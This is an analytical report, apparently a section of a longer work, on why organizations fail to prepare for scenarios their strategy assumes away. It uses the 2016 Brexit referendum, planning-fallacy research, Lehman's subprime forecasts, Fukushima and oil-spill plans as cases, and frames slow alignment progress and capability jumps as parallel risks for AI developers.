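# Why organizations fail to prepare for scenarios their strategy assumes away, and lessons for AI developers

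## What it means for a plan to assume a scenario away

An organization assumes a scenario away when its leaders can foresee a bad condition, adopt a strategy that works only if it does not arise, and make no preparations in case it does. Governments, armies and companies have all done this, often with capable people in charge. The companies that build the most capable AI systems may be doing the same. Critics argue that their plans depend on safety research keeping up with AI abilities and on those abilities growing roughly as forecast.

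The British referendum of June 2016 on European Union membership is a clear example of assuming a scenario away. The government did not want to leave, but leaving was one of the two answers on the ballot paper, so nobody could claim it was unimaginable. Within weeks of the vote, ministers and senior officials were explaining to members of Parliament, on the record, why most departments had no plan for it.

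### The 2016 referendum

David Cameron's government wanted Britain to stay in the EU and told the civil service not to plan for a vote to leave. When an MP asked the prime minister early in 2016 whether his office was planning for one, the Cabinet Office replied in writing that officials were working "full-time to support the Government's position". George Osborne, the finance minister, had prepared for trouble in the financial markets but had done little about the terms Britain would seek on leaving. Civil Service World's *Treasury making "significant" contingency plans for Brexit, says George Osborne* quotes his explanation: "It's not what myself, the PM and the great majority of government support."

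On 23 June voters chose to leave the EU, by 51.89% to 48.11%, and Cameron announced his resignation the next morning. Oliver Letwin, the minister preparing the ground for Cameron's successor, described his first week in the job at a Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 5 July, transcribed in *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016). He was assembling a team, gathering facts and preparing options papers. Britain also needed new trade negotiators, because the EU had always conducted trade talks for its members. Letwin could not yet say how many he would have to hire or where he would find them.

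The ban on planning still allowed some preparation. Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, explained its limits that September in evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons Learned from the EU Referendum* (2016). Officials could not talk to the Leave campaign or work out detailed plans, as they would with an opposition party before a general election. They did write papers on alternatives to EU membership, because Parliament had required them. In the last 28 days before the vote, while ministers were campaigning, Heywood's senior team also held an away-day on what they would face on 24 June, including whether to create a separate trade department. He did not think the prime minister knew about it. He declined to call any of this contingency planning, because it had not produced a plan.

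### The reasons ministers gave

Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, said in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016* (2016) that ministers had discussed contingency planning before the campaign began and had decided against it everywhere except the financial markets. He argued that if departments had written papers on the consequences of leaving the EU and the papers had leaked, the public would have taken them for campaigning. He also saw no great urgency, because leaving would take years and Britain could not settle its approach until it knew what the other 27 member states wanted.

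The worry about leaks deserves some weight, because opponents were already calling the government's warnings scaremongering. Crispin Blunt, the committee's chair, replied that officials prepare for a possible change of government before every general election and that this work never leaks. Simon McDonald, the top official at the Foreign Office, thought this was a poor comparison. He said an election may bring in new ministers, whereas officials "knew through this campaign" that the government would stay until 2020.

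McDonald's answer is hard to reconcile with Letwin's main defense, that nobody could have imposed a negotiating plan on a new prime minister. Cameron had said before the vote that he would stay on even if he lost, as Hardman reported in the *Spectator*, so there was not supposed to be a new prime minister. Letwin's defense also covers only the negotiating strategy. He was now hurrying to put together a team, facts and options papers that, by his own account, were neutral between strategies. Officials could have started on them in the spring.

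Heywood's objection is harder to dismiss. Leave campaigners disagreed about what leaving meant, so officials had no single outcome to plan for. They did study a five-point program that some campaigners published shortly before the vote, but very little of it happened. Heywood doubted that he could usefully have done much more.

An earlier government had done more to prepare. Before the 1975 referendum on the same question, officials and ministers spent over a year planning for withdrawal, although polls consistently put the government's side ahead (Aqui, 2019). They worked on how long withdrawal would take to negotiate, what it would cost, and what would happen to tariffs and farm subsidies. *Officials were ready for Brexit in the past* (LSE, 2019) rightly cautions that the two votes took place in different circumstances and that nobody can say for certain that the 1975 plans would have worked.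 But the 1975 planning shows that a British government could plan for a result it opposed, and later governments did so again when they prepared for leaving the EU without an agreement.

Two parliamentary committees harshly criticized the decision. In July 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee called it "gross negligence" and concluded that it had deepened the uncertainty after the vote and made the new government's task "substantially more difficult" (quoted in Foster, *Brexit*, *Civil Service World*, 2016). The following April, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, whose inquiry had heard testimony from Heywood, found "no adequate reason for a refusal to prepare for either eventuality" in *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017). It recommended that in any future referendum officials prepare for both results, in contact with both campaigns. Both chairs had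 campaigned for Leave, but the ban itself is not in dispute, since ministers freely admitted it. How much harm it did is less clear, and Heywood maintained that his officials had not started from nothing.

### Surprises, accepted risks and excluded scenarios

Sometimes an organization is unprepared because nobody in charge could reasonably have described the event beforehand. It can hold general reserves against such a surprise, but it can hardly write a plan for one. A Leave vote, by contrast, was foreseeable, and the Foreign Affairs Committee had published a report on its implications two months before polling day.

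In other cases, leaders see the danger, estimate how likely and how harmful it is, and decide that preparing for it isn't worth the cost. Knowingly accepting a risk in this way can be good management. For example, a city where it snows once in twenty years may sensibly own no snowplows.

A scenario assumed away is also foreseen, but planners leave it out because the strategy has no place for it. Blunt asked Letwin why the national security strategy made no mention of a British exit, and Letwin replied that "the strategy of the Government included remaining in the EU". *Lack of post-Brexit defence planning put politics over security, says committee* (Foster, 2016) reports that the 96-page strategy, meant to cover five years, had only one paragraph on the referendum. Letwin offered no estimates in his reply and treated the government's aim as if it were a fact about the future. This report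 seeks to explain this kind of exclusion, and discusses surprises and accepted risks mainly for contrast.

The line between accepting a risk and excluding a scenario is not always clear, and the referendum is closer to that line than the phrase "gross negligence" suggests. Ministers did discuss the matter, and they identified a real drawback of preparing, the danger of leaks. But none of the reasons they gave the committee concerned how likely a Leave vote was, and only Hammond's remark about the slow timetable touched on how much harm a Leave vote would do without a plan. In 1975 the government prepared even though polls showed its side safely ahead, while Cameron's government did not prepare even though, as The Independent noted, polls showed a close race. Two cases cannot settle much, but one would expect the reverse if the odds had driven the decision.

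### Assumptions, plans, triggers and hedges

A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would force a major change of plan. For the Foreign Office, one such assumption was that Britain would stay in the EU. It had posted its diplomats on the understanding that much of Britain's business with its neighbors went through Brussels, and Hammond accepted that he would have to review the postings. A less noticed assumption was that Cameron's government would last until 2020. Both failed within a few hours of each other, so the country needed a new policy toward Europe when, as Letwin repeatedly told the committee, nobody in office had the authority to choose one.

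Financial markets were the exception to the ban, and the preparations there illustrate the remaining terms. In March 2016 the Bank of England judged the referendum the most significant near-term domestic risk to financial stability and prepared for it with the Treasury.

A contingency plan consists of actions, resources and authority that an organization arranges in advance for use if a stated condition arises. The Bank of England's main resource was lending capacity. According to its *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2016), commercial banks had already placed enough collateral (assets pledged against a loan) with it to borrow more than £250 billion through its normal facilities. The Bank also had the authority it needed, because lending to banks that are short of cash is part of a central bank's ordinary job and required no decision from a new prime minister.

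A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that puts a contingency plan into effect. For the Bank of England in 2016, the trigger was the declared result of the EU referendum. On the morning of 24 June, the governor, Mark Carney, announced that £250 billion was available to banks, along with foreign currency if they needed it (*Statement from the Governor of the Bank of England*, 2016). He also said that he and the chancellor had been in touch through the night.

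A hedging action is a step taken now to limit the damage if an assumption fails. In early March 2016, the Bank of England scheduled three extra auctions of loans to banks for 14, 21 and 28 June, with each loan lasting nearly six months (*Additional Indexed Long-Term Repo Operations*, 2016). Two of the auctions fell before the Brexit vote, and none depended on its result. A contingency plan, by contrast, is used only if its trigger occurs.

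Between 23 June and 1 July, sterling fell 9% against a basket of other currencies and the shares of British banks fell 20% on average, yet the banks' overall funding costs were roughly unchanged, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2016). Letwin, Hammond and Heywood all credited contingency planning, but they had an interest in doing so, and the Bank attributed much of the resilience to capital that banks had built up over the previous seven years. It is therefore unclear how much the plan contributed, though it was at least one that people could carry out on the day.

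Many plans fail that test. A paper plan is a contingency plan that exists as a document but nobody could carry out as written. If Letwin had found a finished negotiating strategy in Whitehall that June, it would have been a paper plan until someone hired the trade negotiators to carry it out.

The Bank's task was easy in one respect. A referendum has a fixed date and an official count, so nobody could dispute whether the trigger had occurred. Many assumptions that plans depend on fail gradually, with no single event to settle the question, and people who have staked a lot on them can keep believing for a long time that they still hold.

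### The two AI scenarios

In this report, an AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies train a model on enormous amounts of data rather than programming its abilities line by line, and they learn much of what it can do by testing it afterward. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended and remain responsive to human oversight, and the methods for it are still imperfect.

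A developer's scaling plan is its schedule of larger training runs, with the computing power and money committed to them. Its safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. These frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. One such level might be useful help with building a biological weapon. A developer in trouble could consider pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A lead is how far ahead, in time, one developer or country is of its nearest rival, and so roughly how long it could spend on pacing before the rival caught up.

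Developers and their critics have written about both of the bad conditions at issue, so no one could plausibly claim later that either was unforeseeable. The dispute is over whether developers have prepared for these conditions, knowingly accepted them as risks, or assumed them away.

One scenario a developer's scaling plan can assume away is slow alignment progress. Such a plan depends on safety research being ready when the models are. If alignment research goes slower than developers hope while scaling stays on schedule, the developer ends up with a model far more capable than the last one and no reliable way to make it behave as intended, or to check whether it does.

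The other scenario is a capability jump, a gain in model ability that is larger or earlier than the developer's forecasts and safeguards allowed for. A new model might cross a capability threshold a year or two earlier than the developer expected, before anyone has built the safeguards that threshold requires. The load-bearing assumption here is that abilities will grow gradually enough for testing to give warning.

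## The view that planners misjudge the odds of failure

The simplest explanation for a missing plan is that the planners thought they would not need one. People who design a strategy spend their time working out how it will succeed, and their account can be so convincing that they give far too little weight to what might go wrong. On this view, an organization will prepare too little even if nobody in it is dishonest or afraid of the boss.

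Much of the experimental evidence comes from students with deadlines, whose forecasts researchers can easily compare with what happened.

### Students and their deadlines

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing an honors thesis. They asked each student for a realistic submission date, then for one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could and another assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. On average the students predicted 33.9 days, with a best case of 27.4 and a worst case of 48.6. They took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

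Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had called most likely, and slightly under half finished by their worst-case date. Their predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). But on average, the predicted dates were about three weeks too early.

Buehler and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the students were reporting hopes or trying to look efficient. They told some participants that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results, but the warning made no difference. Participants said on average that they were 74% sure of finishing their academic work by the date they gave, and 37% of them did. In a third experiment, students thought aloud while predicting. Plans for doing the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3%, and problems they had met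 in the past 1%.

*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) tested several ways of making people picture failure, and none improved their forecasts. Picturing failure should have helped if people forecast badly because they picture only success. In the first experiment, students with an assignment due within three weeks wrote a best-case, a worst-case or a realistic account of how they would complete it. Independent raters gave the realistic accounts 7.4 out of 10 for optimism, close to the best cases (8.5) and far from the worst cases (2.7).

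Students who wrote a worst case said they would finish most of a day late if it happened. But they then predicted they would really finish more than a day before the deadline, no later than the other students predicted. Nobody in the experiment expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth of them did. In another experiment, students wrote three different accounts, and only the first had much bearing on their forecasts.

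The students might have ignored the bad scenarios because they found them far-fetched. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people about to file their income taxes to write pessimistic but plausible accounts. The writers agreed that their accounts were plausible but did not change their forecasts. Strangers who read the same accounts did take them seriously. They predicted a filing date 21.6 days before the deadline after reading an optimistic account and 6.4 days before it after reading a pessimistic one. Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that people disregard bad scenarios about their own projects because they want to believe that things will go well. This gives some reason to doubt remedies such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. But the strangers overreacted to the pessimistic accounts, whose writers filed about a week earlier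 than the strangers predicted.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. People commit it when they are confident that their own project will go as planned even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky traced it to the evidence that forecasters use. Forecasters who take the inside view work through the details of the case at hand, such as the chapters left to write and the free afternoons for writing them, while those who take the outside view ask how similar cases turned out. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a formal version of the outside view, in which project managers collect similar projects, work out the spread of their results, and compare the new project with them.

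The outside view is very useful because planners can apply it without knowing what will go wrong. A student who cannot foresee a broken computer or a sick relative can still find out that most theses are finished late.

People often know their own record and set it aside anyway. In a fourth experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave students a short computer assignment. Some were first asked how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, and they said about a day. They then predicted that they would finish this one much sooner, and 38% met their prediction, not significantly more than the 29% among students who had not thought about their record first. A third group also had to work out what date their record implied and describe how events might lead to it, and 60% of them finished by the time they predicted. Their forecasts were still off by almost two days on average, about as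 much as everyone else's, but the errors were now pessimistic as well as optimistic. This is an improvement for someone deciding whether to prepare, because optimistic mistakes usually do more harm.

The students who finished late tended to blame temporary causes specific to that assignment, so they could still expect to do better next time. Outsiders were more pessimistic. Buehler and colleagues asked them to forecast for students who had expected to take 5.5 days and actually took 6.8, and the outsiders predicted 8.5.

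Essays and tax returns differ greatly from the work of governments and banks, but Buehler and colleagues also mention closer cases, including engineers who consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in 1963 for $7 million, and a scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. But Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that promoters of big projects may also understate the cost on purpose to win approval. A late building doesn't show whether its planners made a mistake or understated the figures deliberately, so written probabilities are better evidence of what people believed.

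### Lehman's five house-price paths

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers wrote down such probabilities for American house prices to estimate how much investors might lose on bonds backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit histories. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) collected this report and others for *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* to find out what the industry had expected. They disguised the banks' names, but *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) identifies this one as Lehman.

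The analysts estimated the share of the lent money that a typical pool of mortgages would lose on each of five paths for house prices. Foote and colleagues give losses of 11.1% and 17.1% for the two worst paths and a range of 1% to 6% for the other three. In the table, the losses for those three are round numbers within that range, marked as assumed. The expected loss is the sum of the five losses, each multiplied by its probability.

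| House-price path | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive: up 11% a year | 15% | 1% (assumed) | 0.15 |
| Modestly aggressive: up 8% a year | 15% | 3.5% (assumed) | 0.53 |
| Base: growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 6% (assumed) | 3.00 |
| Pessimistic: flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% | 1.67 |
| Meltdown: down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% | 0.86 |

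The expected loss totals about 6.2%. Suppose the analysts had given the meltdown a probability of 25% and scaled down the other four paths in proportion. Those four have an average loss of 5.6%, so the expected loss would be 0.25 × 17.1 + 0.75 × 5.6, or about 8.5%. With a meltdown probability of 50%, it would be about 11.4%.

A fivefold increase in the probability of a meltdown therefore raises the average loss by little more than a third. But few investors held an equal share of the whole pool. Banks divided each pool into bonds of different grades, and the lowest grades took the first losses. According to Foote and colleagues, only the meltdown threatened any of the bonds with the top rating, AAA. For investors who held those bonds, raising the probability of a meltdown from 5% to 25% would have made losses five times as likely.

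House prices then fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. By 2012, analysts expected similar pools to lose about 22%, so Lehman's estimate of 17.1% was roughly right and, if anything, too low.

Gerardi and colleagues separate the two possible mistakes with a simple equation, in which *f* stands for foreclosures, *p* for house prices and *t* for time:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The growth in foreclosures equals their sensitivity to house prices multiplied by the change in those prices. Most analysts judged the sensitivity well but expected the wrong change in prices. The rating agency Standard & Poor's misjudged the sensitivity. When it tested a price fall of 30% for half of the homes and 10% for the rest, it predicted losses of only 5.8%, less than half of what analysts at one bank calculated for the same case.

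Many people in the industry seem to have sincerely believed that prices would keep rising. Executives at Bear Stearns, the bank most closely associated with subprime lending, had put their own money into two of its hedge funds, which lost enormous sums on subprime securities. Foote and colleagues conclude from this and similar evidence that distorted beliefs, rather than distorted incentives, caused the crisis. The beliefs were slow to change. Analysts at another bank saw "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and thought prices were "near the bottom" in September 2007, before beginning their November update with the word "UGLY!"

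It is less clear that the analysts neglected the outside view. One bank's report in December 2005 called a national fall in house prices a remote risk because prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. This reasoning relied on the record of similar cases, but the record was short. The economist Robert Shiller showed that from 1890 to 2004, house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation. The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages, calculated that prices would have to drop by almost 40% to return to their trend since 1975. He bet on a fall and made $15 billion. Telling planners to consult history is therefore not enough, because they also have to choose which period to consult, and a planner who wants good news can usually find a period that supports it.

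None of this proves that 5% was the wrong number in August 2005. Events with a 5% probability sometimes happen, and Gerardi and colleagues think that a person could have been sincerely convinced at the start of that year that prices would not fall much. The experiments are better evidence of bias because many people in them erred in the same direction. A stronger objection to Lehman's forecast is that it was lopsided. The analysts gave a combined 30% probability to price growth of at least 8% a year, and even their middle path was optimistic by historical standards.

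### Britain's influenza plan

Lehman's analysts considered five futures, but British officials preparing for a pandemic concentrated on one, a new strain of influenza. The government's 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop such a virus from spreading, so officials planned mainly to cope with the sick and the dead and made little preparation for mass testing or quarantine. Yet SARS, a coronavirus disease like Covid-19, had reached more than two dozen countries in 2003, and health authorities had stopped it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

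Before 2020, many assumed that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world, VaccineNation notes. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, explained in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) that she had set out to establish whether the country had been ready and, if not, why. She concluded that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (quoted in the Western Standard).

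Part of her explanation was groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to see a matter in the same way. Dunton (2024) writes in *Covid Inquiry* that the inquiry held civil servants, experts and ministers all responsible for groupthink and judged it, on balance, a "systemic flaw". Groupthink often undermined the experts' advice too, according to The Independent's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report calls for 'radical reform' in pandemic planning* (2024).

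Misjudged odds explain only part of this case. British officials did not think a pandemic was unlikely, and an influenza pandemic topped the government's own list of risks. Their mistake was to treat influenza as the only kind of pandemic. This fits the psychological research. Reviewing earlier studies, Newby-Clark and colleagues note that people who imagine the future typically come up with one scenario or very few. Once officials had a detailed plan for influenza, they may have felt they had dealt with pandemics in general.

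The charge of groupthink is harder to assess because it could mean two things. If the officials and experts each made the same honest mistake, the psychology of forecasting explains a good deal. But some of them may have had doubts and kept quiet, or spoken up without effect, and then we would have to ask what made it unwise to disagree.

### What misjudged odds leave unexplained

Even a 5% chance of a meltdown is a reason to prepare. Suppose the owner of a $1 billion pool of mortgages could arrange in advance to halve the loss in a meltdown, saving $85.5 million. The arrangement would be worth up to about $4.3 million at a probability of 5% and about $21 million at 25%. At any probability, it would be worth more to an owner whom the full loss would ruin. The odds determine how much to spend on preparing, but they seldom justify spending nothing. Lehman's analysts had the meltdown losses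 in their own tables but, Gerardi and colleagues report, "devoted no time" to discussing the consequences.

A defender of the psychological view can answer that the analysts wrote down 5% but treated it as zero. Newby-Clark and colleagues showed that people can describe a bad outcome, call it plausible and then forecast as if they had never thought of it. This is probably the best reply, but it doesn't apply easily to house prices. The people in those experiments were predicting their own work, and they may have ignored obstacles because they expected to overcome them. Newby-Clark and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of the 1976 presidential election, in which imagining that a candidate would win did change people's forecasts. No analyst at Lehman could expect to overcome a national fall in house prices by working harder. Forecasts of AI progress fall somewhere in between,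 since a developer controls its research schedule but doesn't fully control what a larger model can do.

A second difficulty is that the experiments tested individuals, and Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for groups. Large organizations employ many people who did not write the strategy and are not attached to it. If those people forecast as the outsiders in the experiments did, they should, if anything, be too pessimistic. Banks had entire departments of risk managers, and Löffler (2009) argues that their standard methods were good enough to warn of the housing crash. He suggests that either the risk managers failed to use these methods or senior managers overruled the results. If senior managers overruled the results, the bank had a warning and failed to act on it.

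The referendum is the hardest case for this view to explain. Ministers may well have been overconfident, but Osborne prepared for the financial side of a Leave vote and did little about the rest, even though his estimate of the chance of a Leave win must have been the same for both. He may have thought the danger in the markets was more urgent, but the reason he gave was about what the government wanted.

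## The view that organisations discourage people from preparing

Osborne's explanation suggests another reason organizations do not prepare. The people in charge may see a danger clearly and still do nothing, because preparing has immediate drawbacks for them and they would suffer for their neglect only if the worst happened.

A manager who wants to buy flood doors for a power plant has to find the money this year and explain why the plant was considered safe without them last year. The doors will look like a waste if no flood comes, and even if they keep one out, little will happen, and managers are seldom promoted for preventing damage.

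### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this problem in American presidential elections. They compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in each county. The party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but it gained none for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A president who cared only about votes would therefore spend on relief rather than preparedness.

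Other estimates of the savings are lower. The National Institute of Building Sciences (2019) put them at about $6 for each dollar of federal grants for reducing disaster damage, which is still an excellent return. It is harder to establish whether politicians neglect preparedness because voters ignore it. Election results can show that voters don't reward preparedness, but evidence that anyone decided against preparing for that reason has to come from inside an organization. The trials that followed the Fukushima accident produced an unusual amount of such evidence.

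### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The emergency generators started as designed. Then a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out most of the backup power, including batteries. The operators could no longer cool the three reactors that had been running, and the fuel in all three melted.

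TEPCO had a warning in 2008, almost three years earlier. In 2002 a government research body had concluded that a magnitude 8 earthquake of the kind that causes large tsunamis could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's design height for a tsunami, less than 6 meters, came from a method that assumed no such earthquake there. New safety rules in 2006 required the company to check again. The journalist Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, used trial testimony and internal documents to reconstruct the company's response. In the spring of 2008, engineers working for TEPCO calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 meters could hit the plant, where the ground around four of the six reactors was 10 meters above the sea. The company's tsunami specialists began studying a seawall and an offshore breakwater.

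Their managers disliked the number. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the department's second in command, told prosecutors that he felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with it and thought it unrealistic to build defenses against such a wave, though he admitted having no particular scientific grounds. On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to keep the old design height until it answered. Makoto Takao, one of the specialists, testified that he "lost heart". One of his subordinates expected the society to confirm the danger anyway, and their group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, thought Muto was buying time.

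The specialists tried again in 2009, proposing a team to link the work of the separate groups in their department. Sakai consulted the manager responsible for protecting equipment against earthquakes, who asked whether busy manufacturers could be expected to design for a wave of unknown height. Sakai had to agree that they could not, and the work was delayed again. The height was officially unknown only because Muto had caused the first delay by sending the question away for study.

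That team might have made a great difference, because no group at TEPCO understood the whole danger. The tsunami specialists knew how high the water might rise, but they were civil engineers and did not know what it would do to a reactor. Some reactor engineers thought it obvious that flooding the site would cut the power and that the plant could not cool its reactors without power, but they were much less convinced that such a wave would come. The tsunami specialists had so little access to senior managers that Sakai urged his staff to take up smoking so they could meet the managers in the smoking room.

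The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2015 that TEPCO had taken no interim measures in response to the higher estimates and that Japan's regulator had not required any. Japanese safety guidelines also exempted plant designers from considering a long loss of power, on the grounds that workers could be expected to restore the power lines or repair the generators. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission (2012), which called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster", found that regulators had even asked the power companies to write the justification for not considering such a blackout.

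A fear of alarming the public affected emergency drills too. After an earthquake damaged another TEPCO plant in 2007, the plant's prefecture, Niigata, planned a drill for a combined earthquake and nuclear accident. *Fukushima in review* (Funabashi and Kitazawa, 2012) reports that the national regulator advised against it because it would cause residents unnecessary anxiety. In 2010, the prefecture held the drill with heavy snow in place of the earthquake.

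TEPCO at first insisted that its employees could not have imagined such a tsunami. But by October 2012 a reform task force at the company had acknowledged a fear that disclosing TEPCO's tsunami studies would lead to an immediate shutdown of the plant (TEPCO, 2012). The company had added no new measures against severe accidents since 2002, partly because they might help people suing it, worry local residents and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. Meanwhile, according to Claims Journal (2012), it was "obsessed with fixing minor safety problems" to improve its operating record.

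These admissions are fairly strong evidence. TEPCO had reason to look remorseful, since the government had recently taken control of it, but the admissions could also hurt its former directors in court. Okuyama reports that, for that reason, two departments fiercely opposed making such self-criticism official. He also describes a meeting on 3 March 2011 at which TEPCO's representatives asked government officials to reword a draft that warned that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast near the plant. On 8 March, three days before the tsunami struck, the officials added that there was too little data to be sure.

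Fear of the consequences was one cause, but TEPCO's list also includes complacency about severe accidents, and the IAEA describes a "basic assumption" throughout the industry that Japanese plants were safe. People who would be harmed by admitting a danger may sincerely come to believe that it is small.

### How denial spreads

The economist Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a mathematical model of how a whole group can come to deny bad news, even though nobody in it punishes dissent or learns anything from the others. The members of the group share a project, and all of them see the same news about it, which is good with probability *q*. If the news is bad, each member either faces it or puts it out of mind. Each then decides whether to carry on with the project, at a personal cost *c*. Later, each receives

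U = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

Here *e* is 1 for a member who carries on and 0 for one who stops, and *ē* is the average of *e* among the other members. The number α measures how much a member's outcome depends on his own choice, and 1 − α measures how much it depends on the others' choices. The value of carrying on, θ, is θ<sub>H</sub> after good news and θ<sub>L</sub> after bad news. In a dangerous project θ<sub>L</sub> is negative, so carrying on after bad news does harm.

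The members also feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome. Bénabou models this by adding their expected payoff, multiplied by a number *s*, to the payoff they eventually receive. A member who accepts bad news therefore feels some dread in the meantime. Denying the news lets them feel some hope instead, but they then make a bad decision.

How tempting denial is depends on what the other members do. If they accept the bad news, they stop, and the truth is easy to accept because little harm will follow. If they deny it and carry on, they will do a lot of harm that no single member can prevent. Anyone who accepts the truth then has to dread that harm, which makes denial more tempting. The reverse holds when θ<sub>L</sub> is positive, because the others' excessive optimism then helps everyone and makes the truth easier to bear.

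Bénabou shows that shared realism and shared denial can each sustain themselves, for some values of *s*, if

(1 − q)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>)

The left side is the probability of bad news multiplied by the gap between the project's good and bad values. The right side is the harm each member suffers when all the others carry on after bad news.

Suppose that *q* is 0.9, θ<sub>H</sub> is 10, θ<sub>L</sub> is −4 and α is 0.4. The left side is 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 and the right side is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the condition holds. Let *c* be 1 and *s* be 0.25, and ignore discounting and any effort that denial itself requires. After bad news, one member's total payoff is then:

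| | Member faces the news | Member denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else faces it | 0 | −0.10 |
| Everyone else denies it | −3.00 | −2.85 |

In the bottom row, a member who faces the news loses 2.4 because of what the others do and another 0.6 in dread, a total of 3. A member who joins in the denial loses 4 plus the cost of 1, but gains 2.15 in false hope, for a net loss of 2.85. (The hope is 0.25 × 8.6, because people who habitually forget bad news can be only 90% sure that the news was good.) Denial is slightly better for each member, although they would all be far better off in the top left corner.

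If α rises to 0.8, the right side of the condition falls to 0.8 and the condition fails. Members whose fate depends mostly on their own choices have less reason to join the others in denial. The model therefore predicts that denial is most contagious in close-knit groups whose members cannot easily leave. It also predicts that subordinates tend to copy their leaders, since a leader's mistakes hurt subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes hurt the leader.

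Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market. There is better evidence for the individual steps. Mayraz (2011) assigned people to be buyers or sellers and found that they predicted prices that would suit them, even though they earned money for accuracy. Cheng and colleagues (2012) found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than lawyers and analysts outside the business to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, which is hard to explain if the managers privately expected a crash.

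The model fits TEPCO's managers better than its tsunami specialists. The managers had a lot to lose from the 15.7-meter estimate, and they doubted it without scientific grounds. The specialists worked under them but did not come to share their view. In 2009 the specialists still thought the plant needed new defenses, but they could not get anyone to build them.

### Paper plans

Regulators and the public often reward an organization for having a plan without checking whether it could carry the plan out. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". He studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and recovering from nuclear war. The planners had little or no experience of such disasters, so they reasoned from smaller ones they understood, assuming, for example, that the methods used on small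 oil spills would work on huge ones with more boats. The plans still helped the organizations by reassuring people that experts had the danger under control.

One of Clarke's cases is the wreck of the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that hit a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 257,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, the oil companies' consortium that ran the local terminal, had a state-approved plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels, though the plan described a spill that large as highly unlikely. It promised equipment at the scene in about five hours, but the equipment took about fourteen. The barge that should have carried it was waiting for repairs and had to be loaded first. The sea stayed fairly calm for almost three days, but crews collected very little oil before a storm spread the rest. Wolfe and colleagues (1994), in *The Fate of the Oil Spilled from the Exxon Valdez*, estimated that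 the whole cleanup recovered about 14% of the oil.

BP promised much more in its plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which federal regulators had also approved. It put the worst case at 250,000 barrels a day and listed enough equipment to recover about 490,000 a day. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and the well beneath it leaked about 60,000 barrels a day at first and roughly 4.9 million in all. According to the federal government's *Oil Budget Calculator* (2010), skimming vessels collected about 3% of the total, or some 150,000 barrels in almost three months. BP had planned to be able to recover more than three times that amount in a single day.

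The promised figure was based on how much liquid the skimmers could pump. At sea, oil spreads into a thin, broken layer, so skimmer crews spend most of their time looking for oil or pumping water. BP did better at the well, where it captured about 17% of the oil, but during the spill its engineers had to build and adapt much of the equipment used there.

BP's plan also listed walruses among the sensitive wildlife of the Gulf of Mexico, where there are none, and named as an expert a scientist who had died years earlier. Some other oil companies' plans for the Gulf contained the same mistakes.

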